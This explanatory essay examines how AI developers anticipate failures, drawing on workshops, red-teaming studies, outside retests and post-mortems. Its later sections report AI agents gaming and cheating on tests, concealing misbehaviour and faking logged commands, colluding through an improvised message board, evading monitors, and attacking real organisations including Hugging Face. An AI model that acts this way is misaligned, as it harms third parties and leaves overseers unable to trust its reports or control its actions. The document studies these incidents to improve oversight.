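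Half of the workshops also had an AI tool based on GPT-4.1. Groups discussing the chatbot listed 48 per cent more impacts with the tool, but much of the increase was in benefits. They listed 68 benefits, compared with 29 without it, and 96 risks, compared with 80, an increase of only 20 per cent. For kidney allocation, groups listed 46 risks with the tool and 42 without it. The ten workshops covered each combination of subject, method and AI help only once, so one talkative group could easily explain differences this small.

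Raters judged the chatbot risks identified by groups with the AI tool to be more plausible, probable and severe than those identified by groups without it. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and used AI several times a week, which doesn't qualify them to judge how a kidney allocation system would fail. Even good raters can only give opinions about the future, and a risk they consider unlikely may be worth knowing about. In 2024, for example, they would have thought it unlikely that training a model on insecure code could make it broadly misaligned.

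Govers and colleagues also noticed that the AI tool mostly suggested problems with the model's capabilities, while people suggested more long-term and social risks. A developer who relies on such a tool may therefore get a longer list of the risks developers already think about most. A current model might suggest a wider range of risks. One participant said people became less critical of the tool's ideas when they were short of time, which is probably when real teams would use it.

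*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people who build AI features by writing prompts. It finds news reports of incidents that resemble the user's prompt and suggests who might be harmed. In an experiment with 42 people at a large American technology company, participants became better at identifying possible harms on their own after using the tool. Testing this skill is more informative than asking whether participants liked the tool, but the researchers judged the harms without waiting to see which ones happened. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several similar tools, some of which also draw on published reports. Tools that use these reports can remind developers of failures that have happened elsewhere, but they cannot retrieve failures that nobody has reported.

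A much larger set of written predictions comes from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, which in 2020 required authors to discuss the possible social consequences of their work, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898 statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample of 300. The topics included bias, privacy, labour and the environment.

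The statements had few direct consequences for authors. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers and rejected four of them. These analyses describe what the authors predicted, but not whether those predictions were correct. After six years, someone could check at least the more specific statements.

### Who is on the red team

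Red teams look for inputs that make a system fail, so they seem a good place to test whether people from other disciplines help. A doctor, for example, may recognise a dangerous answer that an engineer would accept. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public can find failures that experts may not anticipate, such as those across languages and cultures.

Many teams seem to have little of this expertise. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use collections of red-teaming prompts. They found that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook who is using a model and in what context. The paper suggests drawing on specialists' knowledge to define harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), citing earlier work, says that most employees who do red teaming have limited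 knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics.

The largest companies may do better. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains how the company works with outside specialists, and Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on its experience with more than 100 products. Both usefully describe practice, but neither makes a controlled comparison of teams with different members. Outsiders can't easily make that comparison themselves. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that specific examples of the harmful behaviour uncovered were public for only half of the exercises it examined.

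Some of the support for involving users consists of opinions. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system that helps ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in generative AI. Its designers developed it after a study with 11 users and seven practitioners. Practitioners found the results insightful and could imagine using them in their work. This suggests that developers might act on users' reports, but it doesn't show how many failures the users found that the developers would have missed.

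*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes a study in which twenty people from often-stereotyped groups tried to make a language model behave harmfully, mostly in 45-minute sessions. Of their 82 attempts, 52 (63 per cent) succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. This shows that people with relevant experience can find such failures quickly, but to show that the experience helped, the researchers would need to know how well other people did at the same task. The 52 successes may also include many examples of the same few failure modes. The work was mentally and emotionally demanding, which companies should consider before asking people to do it.

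Teams are hard to compare fairly because their instructions also affect their results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions varied from a single line to several hundred words. When they gave an AI attacker different instructions and kept everything else the same, its attacks succeeded at different rates. If a company asks its engineers to "find security flaws" and its social scientists to "find anything harmful", it won't know whether a difference in their results comes from the people or the instructions.

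Results also depend on what counts as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging harmfulness on the same model outputs and found that the choice of method could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model seemed safer. If each team judges its own findings, the team with the broader definition of harm will appear to find more failures.

To find out whether a ticket clerk would add more than another engineer, the railway company could give both the same chatbot to test, with the same instructions and time. Someone who didn't know which of them had reported each problem could then group the problems into failure modes. After the launch, the company could check which of them had listed more of the failures that passengers complained about.

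## Independent tests of systems already tested by their makers

Another way to check a developer's foresight is to have someone else test the same system. If a company says its model is right 80 per cent of the time and a customer finds it right only 65 per cent of the time, the company may have missed something. But the customer may have used different data or a different definition of a mistake. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the two tests differed.

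### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save the patient's life. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

The usual measure of such a model is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital.

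The Michigan sample covered 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the alert level that Wong and colleagues examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, catching 843 of the sepsis cases and missing 1,709. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find each case. The model caught 33 per cent of the cases, while random alerts for the same number of patients would have caught 18 per cent. But doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it caught.

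Part of the gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which is little help to the doctor. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

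The accuracy measured for Epic's sepsis model depends on the hospital as well as on the definition of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Those studies also differed in method. But Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model at four American health systems with one definition of sepsis, and its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Most of that variation must come from the patients and from hospital practices, such as how soon doctors order tests. A developer that tested the model at a few favourable hospitals could honestly report a good result and still misjudge how well it would work at another.

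### When the outsiders agreed

The 2026 study was mainly meant to test the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, and it largely confirmed the company's figures for it. Epic had told the researchers in an online meeting that the new version's AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The researchers found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits. The new version addressed earlier criticisms of the method, and each hospital in the study had adjusted it using records of its own past patients, which should reduce the problems caused by using a model on a new population.

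However, most alerts can be wrong even when the AUC is good. Michigan could catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases only by also raising alerts for about 17 per cent of the patients without sepsis. Out of 10,000 patients, roughly 410 had sepsis, so the model would correctly flag 246 and wrongly flag about 1,630. Only 13 per cent of the flagged patients would have sepsis. The score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases also varied from 14 to 37 (out of 100) between the four systems, so a hospital that copied another's alert level could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

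The agreement depends partly on a rule Epic recommended. The researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which removed 10 to 30 per cent of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system. This was reasonable because Epic had found those early scores unreliable, but the published AUC doesn't cover the patients who became ill soonest. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, according to Epic.

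### Radiology and recalled devices

*External validation* means testing a system on data from a place or population that its developers did not use. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed published results for 86 algorithms that make diagnoses from medical images. Of these, 70 (81 per cent) performed worse on the external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 21.

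The review included external tests whether or not independent researchers ran them, so the developers may have run some themselves. A hostile or more imaginative outsider therefore doesn't seem necessary to make a model look worse, since new patients and different scanners can be enough. Some of the drop may also be due to selection. If a team tries several versions and reports the one that did best on its own data, that version was probably a little lucky and will tend to do worse on any new data.

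External data can also be too easy. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, quotes an example in which the external images were a public collection of very straightforward breast ultrasounds. Yu and colleagues found no feature of the studies associated with the size of the drop in performance. A developer can therefore expect its algorithm to do somewhat worse elsewhere, but has little basis for predicting by how much.

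Many AI devices reach hospitals with little testing on patients. In the United States, most get permission through a route called 510(k). *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that this route requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, not to show in a clinical trial that it works. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that, at the time of approval, manufacturers had reported clinical performance studies for only half of the AI devices it examined and said they had done none for another quarter.

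Recalls show some of what this process misses. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, 182 times in all. Of these recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 79 (43 per cent) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

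*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 903 devices, found a weaker connection between clinical studies and recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. After adjustment for other features, a typical device's estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty. Problems with how people used a device were more strongly associated with recalls, though that estimate was also uncertain. If it is right, some manufacturers may understand their software well but misjudge how hospital staff will use it.

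The 2025 study also found that publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. It suggests that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. The companies may also sell more devices, which would make their faults more likely to be discovered. The recalls don't show how well manufacturers anticipated these failures, because no forecasts are available for comparison.

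### Face analysis

An average can hide a failure that affects only some people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall error rates were between 6 and 12 per cent, but the programs made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

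In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the same programs and on two programs from other companies. The table gives the error rates.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
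| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study improved a lot in little more than a year. The two new ones, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates close to those the others had started with, which suggests that publicity helped. But nobody had tested these two in this way before, so they may have been improving too.

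The original three companies hadn't published accuracy figures for this task, so we can't calculate a gap for the first test. It's unclear whether their engineers had missed the problem or had noticed it and not given it priority. The speed of the improvement suggests that the technical problem was manageable once the companies had a reason to work on it. They could have found the problem earlier by taking or buying photographs of a more varied group of people.

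IBM reported that its newer version made errors on about 3.5 per cent of darker-skinned women in a similar set of photographs, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM's figure was much lower even though the company had been told which group to check.

### Defences for image classifiers

In medicine and face analysis, the outsiders usually changed the people in the data. Two re-tests of security measures for image classifiers kept much more of the original test the same. An attacker can sometimes make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences against this and published tests of how well they work.

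In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference, each under the conditions in which its designers had claimed it worked. Six failed completely and one failed partly. They say their experiments did not invalidate the designers' claims for one of the other two. They left out two defences that came with mathematical guarantees, so these results don't apply to designers who had proved their claims.

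More designers then began testing their defences against attacks tailored to them. Almost none did so in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 more recent defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and all 13 fell short of their designers' claims. Twelve of the 13 teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

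This is better evidence of blind spots than the medical studies. The outsiders used code the designers already had, so neither information the designers lacked nor a new population can explain the difference. The outsiders' attacks were also consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to represent different ideas and reported the results for all of them, so they didn't leave out defences that withstood their attacks.

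But as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while its designer must show that no attack can succeed. An attacker also has more reason to keep trying, because a designer can publish once the defence has survived a week of tests, but an attacker has nothing to publish until an attack succeeds.

Skill at this kind of attack probably matters more than being an outsider. Aleksander Mądry helped design the defence whose claims survived in 2018, and was one of the four people who defeated the 13 defences in 2020.

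### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

An outside tester may not even be able to say what a frontier model's result is. In June 2026 METR, one of the groups that later sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says that the test has more than 100 coding tasks.

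The model often exploited faults in the test or used forbidden shortcuts instead of solving the task. METR (2026) detected more of this cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. It calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
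| Not at all (it left those attempts out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts by the same model. METR didn't consider any of them a robust measure of what the model could do. If OpenAI had forecast a time horizon of 100 hours, the forecast could have seemed far too high or far too low, depending on how cheating was scored.

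OpenAI already knew about the model's tendency to cheat. It published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on the same day as METR's results, and R&D World quotes the company as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". OpenAI had also told METR about incidents from its own use of the model, including the model's attempts to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents, since this suggests that it would also catch worse behaviour.

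METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. This check was only partly independent, because METR relied on the general trend in AI progress and on test scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says that their review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

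In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported finding cheating, in this case in all of its evaluations of models' cybersecurity abilities. When a developer and several outside testers all find the same behaviour, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one test.

### Agents that attacked real people

A week after that post, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been giving seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet, 19 times in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

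Such behaviour occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. This gap may overstate the difference between the models, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort to get malicious code into a public software project. That agent used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

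The developers already knew that their agents could attack real organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month, and Anthropic disclosed several incidents of its own. But AISI had never before seen an attempt to deceive real people, and it said it had not anticipated behaviour this extensive and severe. It had decided that giving earlier models open internet access was an acceptable risk, and hadn't reviewed that decision quickly enough as models improved. Being outside the companies helped AISI discover the behaviour but not foresee it, and the discovery came from general security monitoring, not from anyone watching the test.

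OpenAI confirmed the findings, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic said that its published review covered only four other incidents, but that it planned to assess the AISI transcripts too. In those four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions, as is normal in such tests.

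AISI's conditions were unusual as well. It deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards, and didn't tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so this mistake can't be the whole explanation. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The results are therefore good evidence that this kind of failure is possible, but can't be used to estimate how often customers will see it.

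Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected that the developers' own disclosures were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. AISI's results make this less plausible, because AISI is a government tester with no product to sell, and its report embarrassed AISI itself.

In September, AISI published the results of testing GPT-6 Astra in simulations. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI had already seen Mythos 5 attempt one, so it knew what to look for. It found that Astra engaged in this kind of unsanctioned activity more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

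OpenAI had concluded from its own evaluations that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. This conclusion and AISI's result could both be right, because a model can behave better on most tasks and worse on one kind. But a customer who read only OpenAI's conclusion would have expected the opposite of what AISI found. On 9 September, nearly three weeks before AISI published its result, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. The warning was sensible, but it didn't identify the kind of failure or what would trigger it.

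OpenAI also reports that models like Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when instructed to, which is another reason to suspect that the monitors missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because those models might have learned to hide it.

### Why the results differ

In medicine, differences among patients and among hospitals probably explain much of the gap. Developers can anticipate such differences in a general way, and can reduce the problem by testing in more places or, as Epic now does, by letting each hospital adjust the model. They have more difficulty predicting how much performance will drop at a hospital they have never seen.

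It is much harder to tell whether designers missed an attack because they didn't think of it or because they had too little incentive to keep looking, since they would publish the same overconfident result either way. Researchers could test this by paying designers well to break their own defences. If the designers still missed attacks that outsiders found, lack of motivation would be a poor explanation. If they found those attacks, companies might do better to change what they reward than to bring in more outsiders.

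Outside testers are free to look only for failures, which affects some of these tests more than others. The Michigan researchers measured the sepsis model's performance on every hospital stay in their sample, so they couldn't make it look worse by selecting patients it had missed. AISI chose difficult tasks and removed safeguards to see what its agents could do. This is a good way to find serious failures, but a developer that tests ordinary use will report lower failure rates, which may be accurate for ordinary use.

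The published record also makes outsiders look more successful than they are, because people rarely publish tests in which they found nothing wrong. Suppose 20 customers test the railway chatbot, and 16 confirm the company's accuracy figure while four find it much too high. If only those four report their results, every published outside test will contradict the company. The 2026 sepsis study is an exception, but a hospital that finds its software works as advertised usually has no reason to write a paper about it.

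Agreements with developers can distort the record the other way. If a company can block an outside tester from publishing conclusions, as OpenAI could have done with some of METR's, the worst results may go unpublished.

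## Investigations of individual failures

A *post-mortem* is a written investigation of a failure. A retest such as the sepsis study measures how often a system goes wrong, whereas a post-mortem starts from one bad outcome and works back to what people knew before it. Four questions make these cases easier to compare. Had the makers written down this kind of failure beforehand? Did anything warn them? Who noticed it first? And did foresight fail because nobody thought of the failure, somebody dismissed it as too unlikely, somebody overruled a warning, or a safeguard didn't work?

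### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found in its *Vehicle Automation Report* that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

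The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the collision, according to Fortune (2019), and the software first classified her as a vehicle. It then switched between labels, including bicycle and unknown object. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the NTSB's explanation that these changes left the system unable to predict her path correctly. The label affects the predicted path because a vehicle usually stays in its lane, while a person pushing a bicycle may be crossing it.

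The NTSB's finding is about the design of Uber's system, so it doesn't establish whether anyone anticipated this failure. It appears that nobody did, although anyone who has driven through a city could have predicted that people would cross in the wrong place. But an engineer at Uber may have raised the problem and left it for a later version.

The investigators noted at least two earlier occasions when Uber's test cars may have failed to identify a hazard. In one, a car hit a post beside a bicycle lane. Those incidents could have made Uber doubt how well its cars recognised objects in general, but they wouldn't have revealed a particular problem with recognising pedestrians.

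Uber also had a safeguard, a human operator behind the wheel who could take over. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), blamed the crash mainly on the operator, who was looking at her phone instead of the road. This kind of safeguard is valuable because it doesn't depend on predicting the particular failure; an attentive operator could have braked for a pedestrian whether or not the engineers had thought of one. Fixing either the gap in the design or the failed safeguard might have saved Herzberg's life.

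The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of self-driving car tests. It recommended requiring companies that test these cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment to the federal road safety agency, which would evaluate it. This would make companies think about risks and leave a dated record of what they had expected.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault called *sycophancy*. In its account of what it had missed, OpenAI says that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. They had therefore anticipated this kind of failure. But none of the tests the company used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, so it had no measurement that could have led it to stop the launch.

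The tests that OpenAI did run gave good results. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Their approval was poor evidence against sycophancy, because people often like flattery. If, for example, a good update has a 60 per cent chance of winning such a test and a sycophantic one has an 80 per cent chance, a win raises the odds of sycophancy by a third.

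Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over these testers. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight, because the warning was vague. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. If testers had often felt uneasy about updates and most of those updates had turned out fine, overruling them again would have been a reasonable mistake. To judge the decision, we would need to know what the same testers had said about earlier updates.

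The testers' instructions may have contributed to the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that they were told to focus on tone and style, without explicit instructions about sycophancy. OpenAI mentions the testers' concerns in its account, but not what they were told to look for. If the instructions did steer them, this is a real-world example of the effect that Feffer and colleagues found when they gave an AI attacker different instructions.

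Users noticed the fault first, and quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. With that many users, a fault that appears in ordinary conversation can't stay hidden for long, but it can still harm people before it is discovered. This case comes closest to an overruled warning, but a test for sycophancy would probably have helped more than giving more weight to the testers' unease.

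### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

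Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5 per cent were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but running without its usual safeguards.

OpenAI (2024) had described a small version of this failure almost two years earlier, in the system card for its first o1 models. When the target program in a security test failed to start, the model found a badly configured part of the testing system and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the flag. OpenAI considered this benign, but noted that the model had gathered extra resources when its original goal proved impossible. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that it had not seen the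 final version of o1 cheat this way on its security tasks.

That early case also revealed the trigger, a capable model with a task it can't complete. ExploitGym has many such tasks. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Before the break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI could have used its existing results to identify the dangerous tasks, but it analysed them for this purpose only after the break-in.

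OpenAI had also foreseen that agents might try to reach the internet, since its controls on network traffic existed partly to prevent this. It was less prepared for agents in separate tests to cooperate. It had trained its models to work in teams using an official tool, and now believes they generalised from this to improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. That was probably the hardest part to predict, although signs of it had appeared by May.

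### Six weeks of warnings

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission; an OpenAI team noticed this and saw an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alert; staff traced the activity to agents using a message board in an ExploitGym test, but advised that the test didn't need to stop |
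| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service |
| 7 July | Having rebuilt the service, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack |

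The clearest case of an overruled warning came on 27 June, when the staff on call knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended and let them continue. A single alert may not have seemed alarming if most alerts turned out to be harmless. This excuse is weaker for 5 July, when the agents had already taken over part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage didn't realise that the message board existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered. They treated the problem as a security flaw in one service and fixed that flaw. This failure doesn't fully match any of the four ways foresight goes wrong. The leaders didn't overrule the May warning, because they apparently never received it. More imagination wouldn't have helped much, since someone in the company had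 already seen the behaviour.

OpenAI seems undecided about how much to blame itself. Its technical report concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says they "should" have.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found stolen credentials in files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Insiders had seen the behaviour weeks before Hugging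 Face noticed the break-in.

OpenAI had another safeguard that it didn't use in these tests: automated monitors that read the chains of thought of many models in training and of its internal coding agents. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But before making this claim, OpenAI had revised and expanded its monitoring and used the incident to improve its searches for this behaviour, which made the failure much easier to catch than it would have been the first time.

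OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent agents, and messages that drew agents away from their original goals. This partly fits Perrow's theory, because someone could have foreseen each of these problems without foreseeing the combination. But the accidents Perrow describes also happen too fast for people to intervene, whereas OpenAI had about six weeks between its team's observation in late May and the attack. Events moved quickly only near the end, when the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

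The high-reliability school would pay more attention to who could stop the test and what they had to know first. OpenAI's staff saw something wrong on 27 June but decided it wasn't bad enough to stop the test. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, and staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will interrupt some harmless tests, but the person on call no longer has to prove that there is danger.

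### What insiders and outsiders found

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated the same attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report, which the researchers had not seen beforehand.

The two investigations' accounts mostly agree. The agents were trying to get good scores, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Agents with impossible tasks started the cooperation, and the research model did most of the damage. The agents could have had full marks without the attack, because within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit the calculated flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such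 check.

The accounts differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. The initial explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, says that agents gave this reason most often in their chains of thought, though some did want solutions to particular tasks. OpenAI's shorter account is close to METR's view, noting that many agents continued the attack days after finding the correct flag.

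The motive affects what a developer should do next. The agents already had the flags, so hiding the answers better would have done little, though it might have prevented the attack if they had wanted only the answers. It seems more promising to tell agents exactly how they will be scored, or to let them report that a task is impossible. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken.

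METR and OpenAI also differ about the records. METR found 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which an agent made it appear that it was running one command while it ran another. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the investigators and the monitors used different records, but METR thought a scoring model would have used transcripts like METR's own, so the question isn't settled. The faked commands METR found were small, obvious tests, and it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. If agents can falsify the record, a future post-mortem may be wrong even when everyone involved is honest.

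METR also gives a better idea of how common the behaviour was. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90 per cent soon joined in, some only briefly. Quotations alone could give a very different impression of the same agents.

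OpenAI was able to examine the research model's training, which METR could not do, and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more frequent during part of it. In some cases training had rewarded these attempts. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI's staff could in principle have found this pattern before July. An outsider with only the finished model could not have looked for it, and the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose.

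The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May. It could also redact any non-public information, although METR says the report notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to the conclusions. The most embarrassing facts about the warnings therefore come from OpenAI's own report. This counts in favour of OpenAI's honesty about those facts, but also shows how little the public could have learned about them from the independent investigation.

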